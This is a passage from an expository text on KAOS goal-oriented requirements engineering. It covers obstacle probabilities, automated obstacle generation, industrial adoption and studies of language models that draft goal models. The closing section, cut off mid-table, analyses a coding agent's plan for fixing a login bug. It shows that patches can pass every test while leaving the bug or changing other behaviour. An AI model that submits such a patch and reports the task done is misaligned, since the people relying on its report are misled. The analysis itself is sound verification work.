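Antoine Cailliau and van Lamsweerde developed a simpler framework, with a single probability for each goal and each obstacle. The *required satisfaction rate* of a goal is the lowest acceptable probability that it holds, and an ordinary goal has a required rate of 1. The *computed satisfaction rate* is the probability that the goal holds, calculated from the estimated probabilities of the obstacles. Severity is the required rate minus the computed one. The calculation includes only cases in which the goal applies, because otherwise a night with no calls would raise the computed rate.

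Domain experts or past records supply probabilities for the leaf obstacles, and the analyst combines them upwards through the obstacle tree. For an AND-refinement, where the subobstacles must occur together,

P(O) = P(O₁) × P(O₂) × P(O | O₁, O₂)

and for an OR-refinement, where either may be enough,

P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(O₁) × P(O | O₁)) × (1 − P(O₂) × P(O | O₂))

The term P(O | O₁) is the probability that O occurs given that O₁ does. It allows for obstacles that only sometimes do harm, such as a traffic jam that an ambulance gets through in time.

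Here is an invented example. A goal has three independent obstacles with probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%, and each is certain to defeat the goal when it occurs. The goal holds when none of them occurs:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.838

The computed rate is therefore 83.8%. Subtracting the three percentages from 100 would give only 83%, because this counts cases with several obstacles more than once.

In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde works through a larger example with assumed figures for an ambulance service. A crew is in an unfamiliar area 20% of the time, and its satellite navigation fails 10% of the time. When both happen, the crew gets lost in 95% of cases, so the overall probability of getting lost is 1.9%. The ambulance gets stuck in traffic in 2% of cases and breaks down in 0.5%. Combining these three obstacles with the equation for an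 OR-refinement gives a 4.3% chance that a mobilized ambulance is late. The first two obstacles have slightly reduced weights because crews that are lost or stuck in traffic occasionally still arrive in time.

That leaves the goal "the mobilized ambulance arrives in time" at 95.7%. The analyst now combines it with the other leaf goals:

| Leaf goal | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| Allocating an ambulance | 98% |
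| Mobilizing an ambulance that is on the road | 98% |
| Mobilizing an ambulance at its station by fax | 90% |
| Mobilizing an ambulance at its station by phone | 95% |
| Getting the mobilized ambulance to the scene in time | 95.7% |

At a station, either the fax or the phone is enough, so mobilization fails only if both do. If they fail independently, that happens in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. (By the minimality condition for an AND-refinement, one of the two subgoals is superfluous. The condition takes for granted that agents achieve their goals, and backups are useful because they sometimes don't.)

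Van Lamsweerde calculates that 92.8% of incidents get an ambulance in time, 2.2 percentage points below the standard. He gives no figure for the share of ambulances on the road, but the share has little effect on the result, which always falls between 91.9% and 93.3%.

He then tries every combination of obstacles to find which to resolve first. Getting lost, traffic and breakdowns form eight combinations, counting the one with no obstacle. No single obstacle takes the service below 95%, but any two together do, and getting lost plus traffic is the worst pair. On his figures, eliminating only one of that pair would leave the service just under 95%, while eliminating both would bring it to about 96.5%. Because the number of combinations doubles with each further obstacle, he also points to optimization methods that avoid trying them all.

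### When obstacles share a cause

The calculations above assume that obstacles occur independently. Suppose instead that a power cut has a probability of 1% and causes all three obstacles in the invented example. Their total probabilities stay at 2%, 5% and 10%, and they remain independent when there is no power cut.

| | Independent obstacles | With the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| The goal fails if any obstacle occurs | holds 83.8% of the time | holds 85.5% of the time |
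| The goal fails only if all three occur | holds 99.99% of the time | holds 99.0% of the time |

In the upper row, the shared cause slightly improves the result because failures that happen together affect fewer cases than failures that are spread out. (If the experts had left power cuts out of their estimates, the rate would drop to 83.0% instead.) The lower row describes a system with backups, where the shared cause makes failure about a hundred times as likely.

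Letier and van Lamsweerde found a case of this kind in their own mine pump model. The same water sensor started the pump and triggered the alarm that evacuates the miners if the pump fails. If the sensor failed, the mine would flood and the alarm would not sound. They noticed the problem because their method requires the variables in an equation to be independent, and when they traced the pump and alarm variables back to their sources, both led to the same sensor.

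Van Lamsweerde argues that the subgoals of a complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent, but those three conditions are logical and don't rule out a common cause. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, gives the example of a pool that stores spent nuclear fuel, where supplying extra water requires an open valve and a running pump, and both need electricity.

Van Lamsweerde also suggests replacing two dependent obstacles with three independent ones: only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur. But these cases are mutually exclusive and therefore not independent, so an analyst should add their probabilities instead of using the OR-refinement equation. It is usually clearer to make the power cut its own leaf obstacle and count it once.

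### An average or a worst case

In van Lamsweerde's paper, a rate of 95% means 95% of all cases, as in the ORCON standard. Cailliau instead defines the rate as the probability in the system's worst state. If low water triggers an alarm within five minutes with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the system's state, the rate for the alarm goal is 0.1. He chose this definition because it is conservative and because analysts can rarely estimate how much time a system will spend in each state.

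The worst case is a sensible measure for a nuclear fuel pool, but for ambulances it would be far stricter than the standard. When every ambulance is busy, hardly anyone gets help within 14 minutes, and the rate in that state would count as the rate for the whole year.

The definition also causes trouble with Maintain goals. If the water in the pool can ever be low, then there is a state in which "the water is above the low mark" has probability 0, so the goal's rate is 0. Cailliau proposes a version that he considers more realistic:

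□ □≤30min (WaterLevel > Low)

But "always, up to 30 minutes" includes the present moment. This goal is at least as strict as the original, and its rate is still 0. A version that starts from a normal level would avoid the problem:

NormalLevel ⇒ □≤30min (WaterLevel > Low)

States in which the water is already low no longer reduce the rate, which becomes the probability that a normal pool stays safe for half an hour.

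### Uncertain estimates

The leaf probabilities are often guesses. Cailliau distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, which a single percentage does not separate. *Physical uncertainty* is the chance that, for example, a sensor breaks, and engineers can reduce it by changing the design. *Knowledge uncertainty* is the expert's doubt about that chance, and reducing it takes more data or more experts. In his framework, experts can give a range instead of a single figure. The analyst combines the experts' ranges, propagates them up to the top goals, and looks for the obstacles whose uncertainty matters most.

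Suppose the required rate in the invented example with independent obstacles is 80%. The computed rate of 83.8% exceeds this, but if the 10% estimate for the most common obstacle could be anything from 5% to 15%, the result lies between 79.1% and 88.4%, and the goal may miss its target. Varying the estimate for the rarest obstacle from 1% to 3% changes the result much less, with a range of 82.9% to 84.6%. Further research should therefore go into the most common obstacle.

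The same arithmetic helps analysts choose countermeasures. Cailliau selects those that bring the top goals to their required rates at the lowest cost. If the required rate in the example were 90%, eliminating the 10% obstacle would be enough, since it would raise the rate to 93.1%. Eliminating both of the other obstacles would also be just enough, at 90%, but eliminating only one of them would not. An analyst would compare the cost of the first measure with the combined cost of the other two, and should include the obstacles that each measure introduces, such as the locked-up terminals in London.

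Cailliau applied his techniques to a car-pooling system, a lifting system at the company IBA and ambulance dispatch in Brussels, where emergency medical technicians contributed estimates. He chose the fuel pool as his running example because experts had published probabilities for its failures.

### Monitoring obstacles in a running system

Estimates made before launch may be wrong, and conditions may change afterwards, so Cailliau also monitors leaf obstacles while the system runs. The monitoring software counts how often each obstacle occurs and recalculates the rates of the top goals. If a rate falls below the required level, the software selects and applies other countermeasures that the analysts prepared earlier. For example, if ambulance navigation devices began to fail more often, the dispatch software could send crews only to districts they know.

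This needs no complete model of how the system behaves, only the goals, the obstacles and the links between them. But the software can only count obstacles that somebody has identified, and rare ones take a long time to measure. If 0.5% of mobilized ambulances break down, there is a 37% chance of seeing no breakdown in 200 mobilizations. The software also cannot count violations of an Achieve goal that has no deadline, because no finite record can show that the goal will never be met.

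### Finding obstacles by model checking and learning

All these calculations require a list of obstacles. In 2012, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues presented a tool that derives obstacles from a goal and domain properties in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*. The tool combines a model checker with inductive logic programming, a learning technique that searches for logical rules that fit given examples.

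Their small example is a train that must stop at a signal:

StopSignal ⇒ ○TrainStopped

Two domain properties give conditions for stopping: the driver responds, and the signal is visible. The tool and the engineer then repeat this loop:

1. The model checker builds a model of all behaviour that the domain properties allow, and searches it for a violation of the goal. It finds one in which the signal changes to stop and the driver ignores it.
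2. The model checker searches for a success by testing the opposite claim, StopSignal ⇒ ○¬TrainStopped. The counterexample to this claim is a history in which the signal changes to stop and the train stops.
3. The learning program looks for a condition that is true in the violation and false in the success. It returns ◊(StopSignal ∧ ○¬DriverResponsive).
4. The engineer picks the obstacles that seem likely and severe, and may add domain properties. The tool then assumes that the chosen obstacles never occur, and starts again.

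The claim in step 2 is not simply the negation of the goal, because a history in which the signal never shows stop would refute that negation. Such a history satisfies the goal vacuously, and the learning program could learn nothing from it about stopping.

The next round produces the obstacle that the signal is not visible. Alrajeh and colleagues report that the model checker then finds no more violations, so the two obstacles are domain-complete. The two domain properties do not justify this conclusion, because they allow a train to fail to stop even when the driver responds to a visible signal, for example if the brakes are broken. As with the three wheel obstacles on the runway, the list is complete only if the model contains another fact that rules this out.

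### What the tool found in London

Alrajeh and colleagues tested the tool on the London ambulance model. They report that it generated every obstacle that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, plus others. One of the others, that an ambulance loses its allocation after mobilization, resembles the wrong allocations in the inquiry report. However, the comparison with the manual results is weaker than it sounds, because the tool started from similar domain properties. One was that an ambulance must stay mobilized until it arrives, from which van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived their obstacle about retracted mobilizations.

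Some of the results also need a sceptical reader. For the goal that an ambulance's intervention eventually resolves the incident, the tool suggested these conditions, among others:

| Name of the suggestion | What its formula means |
|---|---|
| IncidentNotResolvedByIntervention | An ambulance intervenes and the incident is never resolved |
| PatientNotAdmittedToHospital | An ambulance intervenes and an injured patient never gets into hospital |
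| CriticalCareNotGivenToPatient | An ambulance intervenes and there is some resource that an injured patient never critically needs |

IncidentNotResolvedByIntervention only negates the goal, so an engineer learns nothing new from it. PatientNotAdmittedToHospital is a genuine obstacle because one of the domain properties requires hospital admission.

Despite its name, CriticalCareNotGivenToPatient is not an obstacle, because a patient who doesn't need a particular piece of equipment is no harder to help. The learning program probably suggested it because of the two histories it had to distinguish. In the successful history, a patient needs a resource and gets it, while in the failed one no such need arises. The condition therefore separates the two histories but doesn't explain the failure. Alrajeh and colleagues state a theorem that every learned condition is an obstacle, but this formula,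 at least as printed, does not meet the definition.

They acknowledge that some conditions are too general. In the train example, one such condition was that the driver is unresponsive even when the signal does not show stop. It helped to give the learning program several successful histories instead of one. The violations can also be useful in themselves. In one, an incident was resolved before any ambulance reached it, which exposed a domain property that was too weak.

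The results therefore depend on the engineer, who has to write the goal, define the events, supply the domain properties and limit the form of the rules that the program may learn. The engineer also has to judge which suggestions are likely and severe, since the tool does not estimate probabilities. These judgements can prevent completeness. If the engineer leaves out an obstacle because it seems unlikely, the model checker can keep finding the violation it causes.

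Later work automated more of the response to obstacles. *Risk-driven revision of requirements models* (Alrajeh, Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to revise goals automatically once an obstacle shows they are inadequate.

The tool's vocabulary is a harder limit to remove. Van Lamsweerde applies the loop to the goal of mobilizing an ambulance by phone, and the early rounds identify two obstacles: an unresponsive crew and an ambulance that is not ready. Further rounds cannot identify a broken phone as an obstacle until someone adds to the model the property that a responsive crew requires a working phone.

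## Use and results in industry

In most of the cases so far, researchers built a model from published documents. Consultants have also used KAOS for paying customers. The account of those projects comes from van Lamsweerde, who helped create the method and worked on many of the projects, so it should be compared with other people's findings.

### The CEDITI projects

Van Lamsweerde's 2004 keynote, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice*, describes about 20 industrial projects at CEDITI, a spin-off from his university. The customers worked in fields such as telecommunications, aerospace, steel, car making, publishing, food, pharmaceuticals and health care. Their systems included a phone service over television cable, a newspaper's back office and a way of managing supermarket discounts. Two projects in air traffic control were only preliminary studies.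 In his 2008 retrospective, van Lamsweerde puts the total at about 25.

He gives the size of seven models, identified only by letters because the projects were confidential:

| System | Goals | Requirements | Agents | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 160 | 80 | no figure |
| B | 56 | 50 | 24 | 59 |
| C | 141 | 164 | 32 | 42 |
| D | 341 | 256 | 8 | no figure |
| E | 640 | 440 | 315 | 86 |
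| F | 171 | 311 | 116 | 36 |
| G | 151 | 108 | 21 | 80 |

C and F have more requirements than goals, so their goal counts can't include the requirements, even though requirements are goals. If the two columns are separate counts throughout, the largest model has 1,080 goals and requirements combined, and the smallest has 106. The 2008 retrospective covers only the same seven models.

A medium-sized project took 3 to 8 person-months, with one or two consultants working for 2 to 5 months. Collecting information took 43% of the effort, with 16% spent on interviews and 27% on transcripts, summaries and other sources. Building the model took 33%, and checking it with the customer, negotiating alternatives and revising it took 9%. Other work took the remaining 15%. The requirements documents were 100 to 300 pages long.

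Most of the projects involved no formal analysis. In 2004, CEDITI was trying out formal tools on a few mission-critical projects, and in 2008 those tools were still research prototypes. The industrial record is therefore mainly evidence about goal graphs, agents and careful prose, and provides little evidence about what customers gain from a proof that the subgoals entail their parent goal.

Van Lamsweerde thinks the goal graphs helped because managers would study them, whereas they had little interest in class diagrams. Asking what could go wrong revealed missing requirements in ordinary business systems as well as in critical ones. Some customers also liked having one graph that showed the current system, the planned one and its likely successor as different branches under shared goals.

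Van Lamsweerde reports that in most projects the customers found the requirements document far better than any they had seen before. Their opinion carries some weight because they were paying for the document. But he doesn't compare the projects with similar ones that used another method, or say how many requirements errors came to light later. The customers were also praising the documents, not the software built from them. He says companies hesitate to invest partly because good requirements don't tell a customer much about the quality of the finished product.

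### What other researchers found

In *Goal-oriented requirements engineering: an extended systematic mapping study* (2019), Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues classified research on all goal-oriented methods without judging its quality. They found 966 publications in a December 2015 search and kept the 246 that were relevant and had at least three citations. KAOS was the framework in 12.6% of these, or about 31 papers, just behind i* at 13.4%.

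Of the 246 papers, 91% proposed something new, and 53% contained a case study, but only 7% contained a controlled experiment and 7% a questionnaire. These percentages cover every framework, so the number of experiments on KAOS could be very small. The figure for experiments is also somewhat uncertain, because coders in trial rounds often disagreed about what counted as a controlled experiment. Their agreement was 0.59 and then 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Horkoff and colleagues had wanted at least 0.67. In the final count, a second coder checked every paper, which should have removed some of the errors.

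In *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?*, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017) re-examined the same set of 246 papers. According to a summary of the same title on the blog Chuniversiteit, 120 of the papers included case studies, and 83.3% of those studies took place in artificial conditions. That leaves about 20 papers that tried a goal-oriented method in a real project. Most case studies tested whether a new approach was feasible, and fewer than a quarter looked at how useful an existing one was. In 86% of the papers, no author came from industry or an applied research institute.

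However, published papers are a poor guide to industrial use. Consultants with confidential projects have little reason to write them up, and the mapping study excluded workshop papers and rarely cited work. Asking companies what they do is more direct.

Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering*, report a survey of 228 organizations in ten countries, carried out in 2014 and 2015. Each organization had one respondent, who could tick several ways of documenting functional requirements:

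| Form of documentation | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Lists of requirements in free text | 42% |
| Use case models in semi-formal diagrams | 39% |
| Process models in free text | 38% |
| Lists in constrained text, such as user stories | 35% |
| Goal models in free text | 26% |

(A use case describes how somebody uses the system to get something done, and a user story is a one-sentence request from a user's point of view.)

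The 26% figure for goal models has a margin of error from 20% to 32%. It is higher than one might expect from the literature on adoption, but a free-text goal model may be only a page of stated objectives. KAOS diagrams would probably count as semi-formal goal models and KAOS formulas as formal ones. Neither form passed the survey's test for common use, which was 95% confidence that more than a fifth of organizations use it. So a fair number of companies write their goals down, but far fewer seem to use them as KAOS recommends.

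*Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), a later survey of people who build AI software, found a similar pattern. Eighteen respondents used use cases, 16 used user stories and 6 used goal-oriented requirements engineering. Three began implementation without considering requirements. Only three respondents were requirements engineers, so at least half of the six who used goal-oriented requirements engineering had some other job. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions about the field as a whole.

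Mavin and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 46 requirements practitioners they knew personally. Chuniversiteit reports that many of them thought in terms of goals but disagreed on what a goal is and how to use one. Those who avoided formal approaches often gave "adoption barrier" or "no need" as the reason. People in the researchers' own networks are likely to know more about such methods than most practitioners, so low uptake among them is stronger evidence that industry makes little use of the methods.

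One barrier may be the number of methods. Horkoff and colleagues found 52 frameworks that each appeared in only one paper. They also found that KAOS and i* researchers cite each other but don't write papers together. A newcomer almost has to choose a side before starting, and Horkoff and colleagues admit that they belong to one.

In 2008, van Lamsweerde called the move into normal practice the biggest challenge. He compared practitioners to smokers who know smoking is bad for them but carry on. The comparison fits only practitioners who already believe the method would help, and those who answered "no need" evidently do not.

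### The cost of formulas

Few engineers know temporal logic, and writing goals in it takes time. In Mavin and colleagues' questionnaire, respondents who had used formal approaches and saw their benefits still worried about the overhead.

Van Lamsweerde's reply is the "two-button" approach, in which analysts write formulas only for critical goals and use ready-made patterns instead of most proofs. He reports that people with no training in temporal logic used the patterns informally, that this worked "surprisingly well", and that the patterns exposed questionable refinements in a number of cases.

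A KAOS project can take 3 to 8 person-months when the analysts mostly leave out the formulas. The breakdown of effort doesn't list formalization separately, so it doesn't show how much effort formalization adds. Van Lamsweerde also doesn't say how many bad refinements the patterns caught or missed.

Informal use of patterns probably catches some kinds of error better than others. A missing subgoal, like TrainWaiting on the railway, stands out even in prose, but someone reading only the goal names would be unlikely to notice a one-step delay, like the slow sensor's in the mine.

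### Graphs with hundreds of goals

A model with 1,080 goals and requirements is too large to show all at once, and the main response to this problem is tool support. CEDITI's consultants used Objectiver, a professional version of an earlier research prototype, and van Lamsweerde believes the projects could not have succeeded without it.

As he described it in 2004, Objectiver had an editor that kept the goal, obstacle, object, agent and operation diagrams consistent with each other. Customers could click through the model in meetings. The tool also generated the requirements document, with sections ordered by the goal graph and filled with the analysts' definitions and diagrams.

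An analyst could also run queries to check the model's structure. Typical rules are that every operation must serve at least one leaf goal and that an agent must be able to control the variables its goals constrain. In a graph of this size, such checks save a great deal of reading. However, they find missing links between elements already in the model, so they do not detect a subgoal that nobody thought of.

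The table of seven models is evidence on this objection, since it shows that small teams have built graphs with hundreds of goals. It doesn't show what happened to the graphs afterwards. Someone has to update a graph as requirements change, or it will soon be out of date. The links in the graph help to trace what a change affects, but in 2008 van Lamsweerde still wrote that effective support for evolving requirements was missing.

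Other research on scale is hard to apply to this question. In the mapping study, 27% of the papers evaluated scalability in some way, but that category includes both the running time of algorithms and the effort required of people. An algorithm's running time doesn't show how hard it is for an analyst to explain 640 goals to a customer.

### Finding the domain properties

Every satisfaction argument depends on Dom, but people who know a domain well often don't think to mention what seems obvious to them. This problem also occurs outside KAOS. Researchers analysed the Austrian and Brazilian responses to the survey that Wagner and colleagues describe, and found that missing domain knowledge was among the most common causes of incomplete or hidden requirements.

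The KAOS reply is to ask experts what each target condition requires, as with the shock absorbers on the runway.

This reply is plausible but is based on examples. Van Lamsweerde gives no figures for how many domain properties the CEDITI interviews uncovered or missed. His breakdown of effort shows only that collecting information from interviews and other sources took 43% of the time.

### Reading the diagrams

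Customers can only correct a goal diagram if they can read it. *Improving the Cognitive Effectiveness of the KAOS Requirements Modelling Language* (Dupriez, 2011) evaluates the KAOS symbols against nine principles for visual notations, such as whether readers can easily tell two symbols apart. The thesis recommends changes for novices, for people who draw diagrams in meetings and for developers of modelling tools, and illustrates them with an online bookshop. It defines a good notation by how quickly, easily and accurately people understand it, which a worked example can't measure.

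Van Lamsweerde, by contrast, found that annotated goal diagrams helped more in discussions with customers in the CEDITI projects than use case diagrams, which he calls fairly vague. But those customers had a consultant present to explain the symbols, so their reaction is weak evidence of how well someone could read a KAOS diagram alone.

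## Language models that write goal models

Collecting information and building the goal model took about three quarters of the effort in the CEDITI projects. Several recent studies use a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, to do parts of this work. How far an analyst can rely on the resulting goal graphs depends on what each study counted as a correct refinement.

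### From interviews to goal graphs

Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 34 transcripts in which graduate students interviewed each other about web applications. Their program works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives four turns of conversation at a time and lists the goals in them. The program repeats this ten times because the output varies.
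2. A clustering algorithm groups similar goals, and the program picks one goal at random from each group.
3. GPT-4o links the goals into a graph by completing a piece of Python code. It may add two or three implied goals.
4. If the code doesn't compile or the graph contains a cycle, GPT-4o generates it again.

Sharfuddin and Breaux compared the extracted goals with lists that the interviewers had written. They found a match for 173 of the interviewers' 249 goals. GPT-4o also found 30 goals in the transcripts that the interviewers had missed. The paper reports a match for 62% of the interviewers' goals, but 173 out of 249 is 69%. The 62% seems to be the share of matched goals among all 279 goals on either list.

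To test the refinements, they generated ten graphs for each of 15 transcripts and labelled a sample of 550 pairs of goals. GPT-4o's output matched the labels for 72.2% of the pairs. It had linked 300 of them, and 76% of these links were correct according to the labels. Of the 250 pairs it had left unlinked, 32% should have been linked.

When the two authors labelled a first sample, their agreement was only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. They then wrote down rules and reached 0.71 on a second sample, after which the first author labelled the rest alone. Under the rules, one goal refines another if it describes a narrower activity, is a step in the other's process, or is the system's way of supporting something a person does.

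These rules sort goals into general and specific ones, but a pair can satisfy them even if the lower goal doesn't guarantee the upper one. Sharfuddin and Breaux count "Receive frequent notifications about rain in real time" as a refinement of "Provide timely and accurate weather information", but an app that reports every shower and gets every temperature wrong satisfies the first goal and violates the second. They acknowledge that their definition covers only OR-refinements, not AND-refinements. In KAOS, though, each alternative in an OR-refinement must guarantee the parent goal by itself, which a single step in a process rarely does.

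*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) applied the same method to 43 interviews with a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, to compare untrained interviewers who had AI support with interviewers who had taken a class. The first author checked 15 of the generated goal models and found 82% of the refinements accurate. The paper gives no criterion for this check and mentions no second rater. If the 82% covers only links that the language model drew, the comparable figure from the earlier study is 76%, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

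Singhal and colleagues also describe the goal models from AI-assisted interviews as more refined, because 65% of their goals were at the lowest level, compared with 60% for the trained group. This percentage measures the shape of the graph and does not depend on whether the subgoals are sufficient for their parent. A goal with four subgoals scores 80%, while a chain of five goals, each refining the one above, scores 20% despite being deeper.

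### Negotiating a KAOS hierarchy

*QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a project description of 58 to 323 words. It uses five language-model agents, which are programs driven here by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Each agent writes requirements from one point of view: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness or responsibility. The software flags pairs of similar requirements, and the model classifies each pair as redundant or conflicting. The agents then exchange proposals and criticisms for up to three rounds, and QUARE arranges the results in a KAOS hierarchy.

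Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five systems, including a library and a self-driving car. They compared it with their own reimplementations of two other frameworks, MARE and iReDev:

| | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements per system | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Clauses of industry standards covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |
| Graphs without cycles or missing parent links | all | all | all |
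| Feasibility, scored out of 5 by a language model | 3.73 | 3.73 | 4.97 |
| Feasibility, scored out of 5 by two people | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.30 |

Every graph passes the structural test, so the test cannot show which framework refines goals best. On feasibility, the language model judge gave QUARE a large advantage that almost disappears in the human scores, which is a reason to be cautious about using a language model as a judge.

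A language model also judged the coverage of standards, and it counted clauses that the requirements only partially satisfied. Cheng and colleagues attribute QUARE's lead to a final step that maps requirements to clauses. They say this step adds annotations without changing the content of the requirements. Some of the lead may therefore come from the annotations.

A follow-up paper, *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), keeps the five systems and the model but resolves conflicts with a formal theory of argumentation. Each proposal, criticism or revision is an argument that can attack others. A solver accepts an argument if nothing attacks it or if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. An auditor can trace why each requirement survived. Three raters gave the justifications for 21 requirements an average of 4.32 out of 5 when they saw this record, and 3.07 when they saw only the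 final list. The difference is unsurprising because the list contains no justifications. Coverage of standards was 84.7%, compared with 98.2% without the argumentation.

The solver uses the attacks between arguments, not the meaning of the requirements. In the paper's main example, the language-model agent for safety proposes a limit of 500 milliseconds and revises it twice after criticism. The solver accepts the final revision. It also accepts the original proposal, because other accepted arguments defeat both of its attackers. A later step merges the two and keeps the final revision as the goal.

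ArgRE also has a check named "refinement completeness", which requires only that every goal above the lowest level have at least one child. Cheng and colleagues state that their automated checks cannot determine whether a safety goal is sufficient for the system or whether it omits relevant hazards.

### Testing a published refinement

The self-driving car has to combine data from its sensors into one picture of its surroundings, a process known as sensor fusion. The language-model agent for safety allowed 500 milliseconds for this so that the car could verify the data, while the one for efficiency demanded a result within 30. QUARE's compromise is an AND-refinement of the goal "Ensure safe and efficient sensor fusion":

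| Label | Subgoal |
|---|---|
| TG2.1 | A fast path delivers a result within 30 ms in at least 99% of cases |
| TG2.2 | A thorough path, triggered by anomalies, finishes within 500 ms without holding up planning |
| TG2.3 | While the thorough path runs, planning continues with the fast path's results |

The entailment test needs a parent goal with a definite meaning, which "safe and efficient" lacks. Here is one reading, based on what the two language-model agents demanded:

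CycleStarts ⇒ ◊≤30ms ResultReady

SensorFault ⇒ ◊≤1s FaultyDataExcluded

The efficiency goal requires a result within 30 milliseconds of the start of every planning cycle. The safety goal requires the planner to stop using a faulty sensor's data within a second. (The choice of one second is arbitrary, and the subgoals would fail with any other limit too.)

The following history satisfies all three subgoals and violates the safety goal:

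| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A bump knocks a camera out of line, and it now places pedestrians two metres from where they are |
| 20 ms | The fast path delivers a result based on the wrong positions, and nothing registers an anomaly |
| Every 100 ms after that | The same thing happens again |

TG2.1 is true because every result arrives on time. TG2.2 and TG2.3 are vacuously true because the thorough path never starts. But the planner uses the faulty data forever, because no subgoal requires anything to detect the fault.

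Adding a subgoal for noticing faults is not enough. The thorough path could finish on time and wrongly report that the camera is fine, or it could report the fault and the planner could ignore it. A refinement that does guarantee the safety goal needs a complete chain from the fault to the response:

SensorFault ⇒ ◊≤a FaultFlagged

FaultFlagged ⇒ ◊≤500ms FaultConfirmed

FaultConfirmed ⇒ ◊≤b FaultyDataExcluded

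Under the milestone pattern, the deadlines add up to a + 500 ms + b, so to meet the one-second limit the car must notice the fault (a) and respond to its confirmation (b) within a combined 500 ms. The published refinement sets a time limit only for the middle step, the check, and requires it to finish on time but not to be correct.

The efficiency goal also fails, because TG2.1 allows 1% of results to be late. With ten planning cycles per second, that is one late result every ten seconds on average, and ten late results could come in a row. TG2.3 does not help because it relies on the fast path, which is the part that is late.

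Even the repaired refinement guarantees only that the planner stops using faulty data within a second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time, so its safety depends on domain properties about braking and traffic. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies KAOS to machine-learning systems, states such a condition explicitly. In its example, detecting a pedestrian crossing and braking appropriately make the crossing safe only if it is visible.

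A structural check would find none of these gaps. If someone deleted TG2.2, the graph would still have no cycles and every remaining goal would still have a parent, but the model would no longer require the car to verify its sensor data.

The three subgoals look plausible because each concerns the subject of the parent goal. The connections between them are missing, but readers tend to supply those themselves. A thorough check "triggered by anomalies" suggests that something detects anomalies, so the missing subgoal is easy to overlook. Scores based on textual similarity don't detect missing subgoals either. QUARE scores 94.9% for preserving meaning, but this score compares the requirements before and after integration, so it cannot reveal a subgoal missing from both.

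### Checks by a solver or a second model

None of the four studies used a theorem prover, model checker or bounded search to test whether subgoals entail their parent. QUARE and ArgRE used a language model to check entailment, but only between requirements and clauses of standards. In QUARE's example, the model classified TG2.1 and TG2.2 as satisfying a clause on the timing of fault detection, although neither subgoal as written requires the car to detect a fault. A second model may therefore fill in the same missing steps as a human reader.

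Some related work does use formal checks. In *Event-B Agent* (2026), a language model plans the refinement steps of an Event-B development, and each step must be proved, which is a much stronger check than looking for cycles. But the requirements begin as ordinary prose, and the proofs cannot detect mistakes in translating them into formulas. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, reports that language models are generally good at repairing syntax but struggle to get the meaning right, so such mistakes are a real concern.

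Another approach limits what the model can write. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Hallucination-Free Requirements Reuse* (2026), the model selects requirements from a fixed catalogue, and an ordinary algorithm checks every selection against the catalogue's rules and can reject those that break them. The algorithm cannot supply a requirement that the catalogue lacks. The two catalogues in the evaluation contain about 60 and 20 requirements.

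The results support using language models to draft goal models. GPT-4o found goals that the interviewers had missed and missed others that they had recorded, so an analyst would benefit from both lists. But none of the four studies measured whether correcting a draft is faster than writing a goal model from scratch, or whether it leaves fewer errors. Three of the studies used language models from 2024. Newer ones may well write better refinements, but structural tests could not show this because the 2024 models already pass them.

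A bounded search would be a more informative test. The language model could propose formulas for a parent goal and its subgoals, and a tool like FAUST could search for a counterexample. An engineer who doesn't know temporal logic could still judge whether a history like the one with the misaligned camera is possible and whether it matters.

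## Checking how a language-model agent breaks down a coding task

A language-model agent that repairs software usually starts by writing a short plan. It then edits files, runs commands and reports that the job is done. The plan refines the user's request, so it has to meet the three conditions for an AND-refinement. This section uses the example request "fix the login bug without changing other behaviour".

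### The login bug

In this invented case, a website lowercases the email address a user types at login, then looks for an account with that address. But it stores addresses exactly as people typed them when they registered. Ann registered as Ann@example.com, so the site looks for ann@example.com, finds nothing and turns her away. Bill registered as bill@example.com and can log in even when his phone capitalizes the first letter.

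The request is an Achieve goal, here with a deadline of an hour:

TaskGiven ⇒ ◊≤60min (Submitted ∧ BugFixed ∧ OthersUnchanged)

BugFixed means that everyone who registered with capital letters can log in with the right password. OthersUnchanged means that every other login attempt gets the same answer as before. A typical plan has three subgoals:

| Subgoal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug in a test | TaskGiven ⇒ ◊≤20min BugReproduced |
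| Patch the program until that test passes | BugReproduced ⇒ ◊≤40min (Submitted ∧ NewTestPasses) |
| Keep the existing tests passing | Submitted ⇒ OldTestsPass |

Under the milestone pattern, the first two subgoals guarantee that the language-model agent submits a patch within an hour and that the patch passes the new test. By the third subgoal, it also passes the existing tests. The proof can go no further, because no subgoal mentions BugFixed or OthersUnchanged. It needs another premise, here called TestsDetectFaults:

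NewTestPasses ∧ OldTestsPass ⇒ BugFixed ∧ OthersUnchanged

In other words, if a patch leaves the bug in place or changes anything else, at least one test fails. With TestsDetectFaults in Dom, the subgoals entail the parent goal. Without it they do not. Suppose the new test logs Ann in with the right password, and the existing tests try Bill's lower-case address with a right and a wrong password. Both of these patches pass all three tests:

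| Patch | Result |
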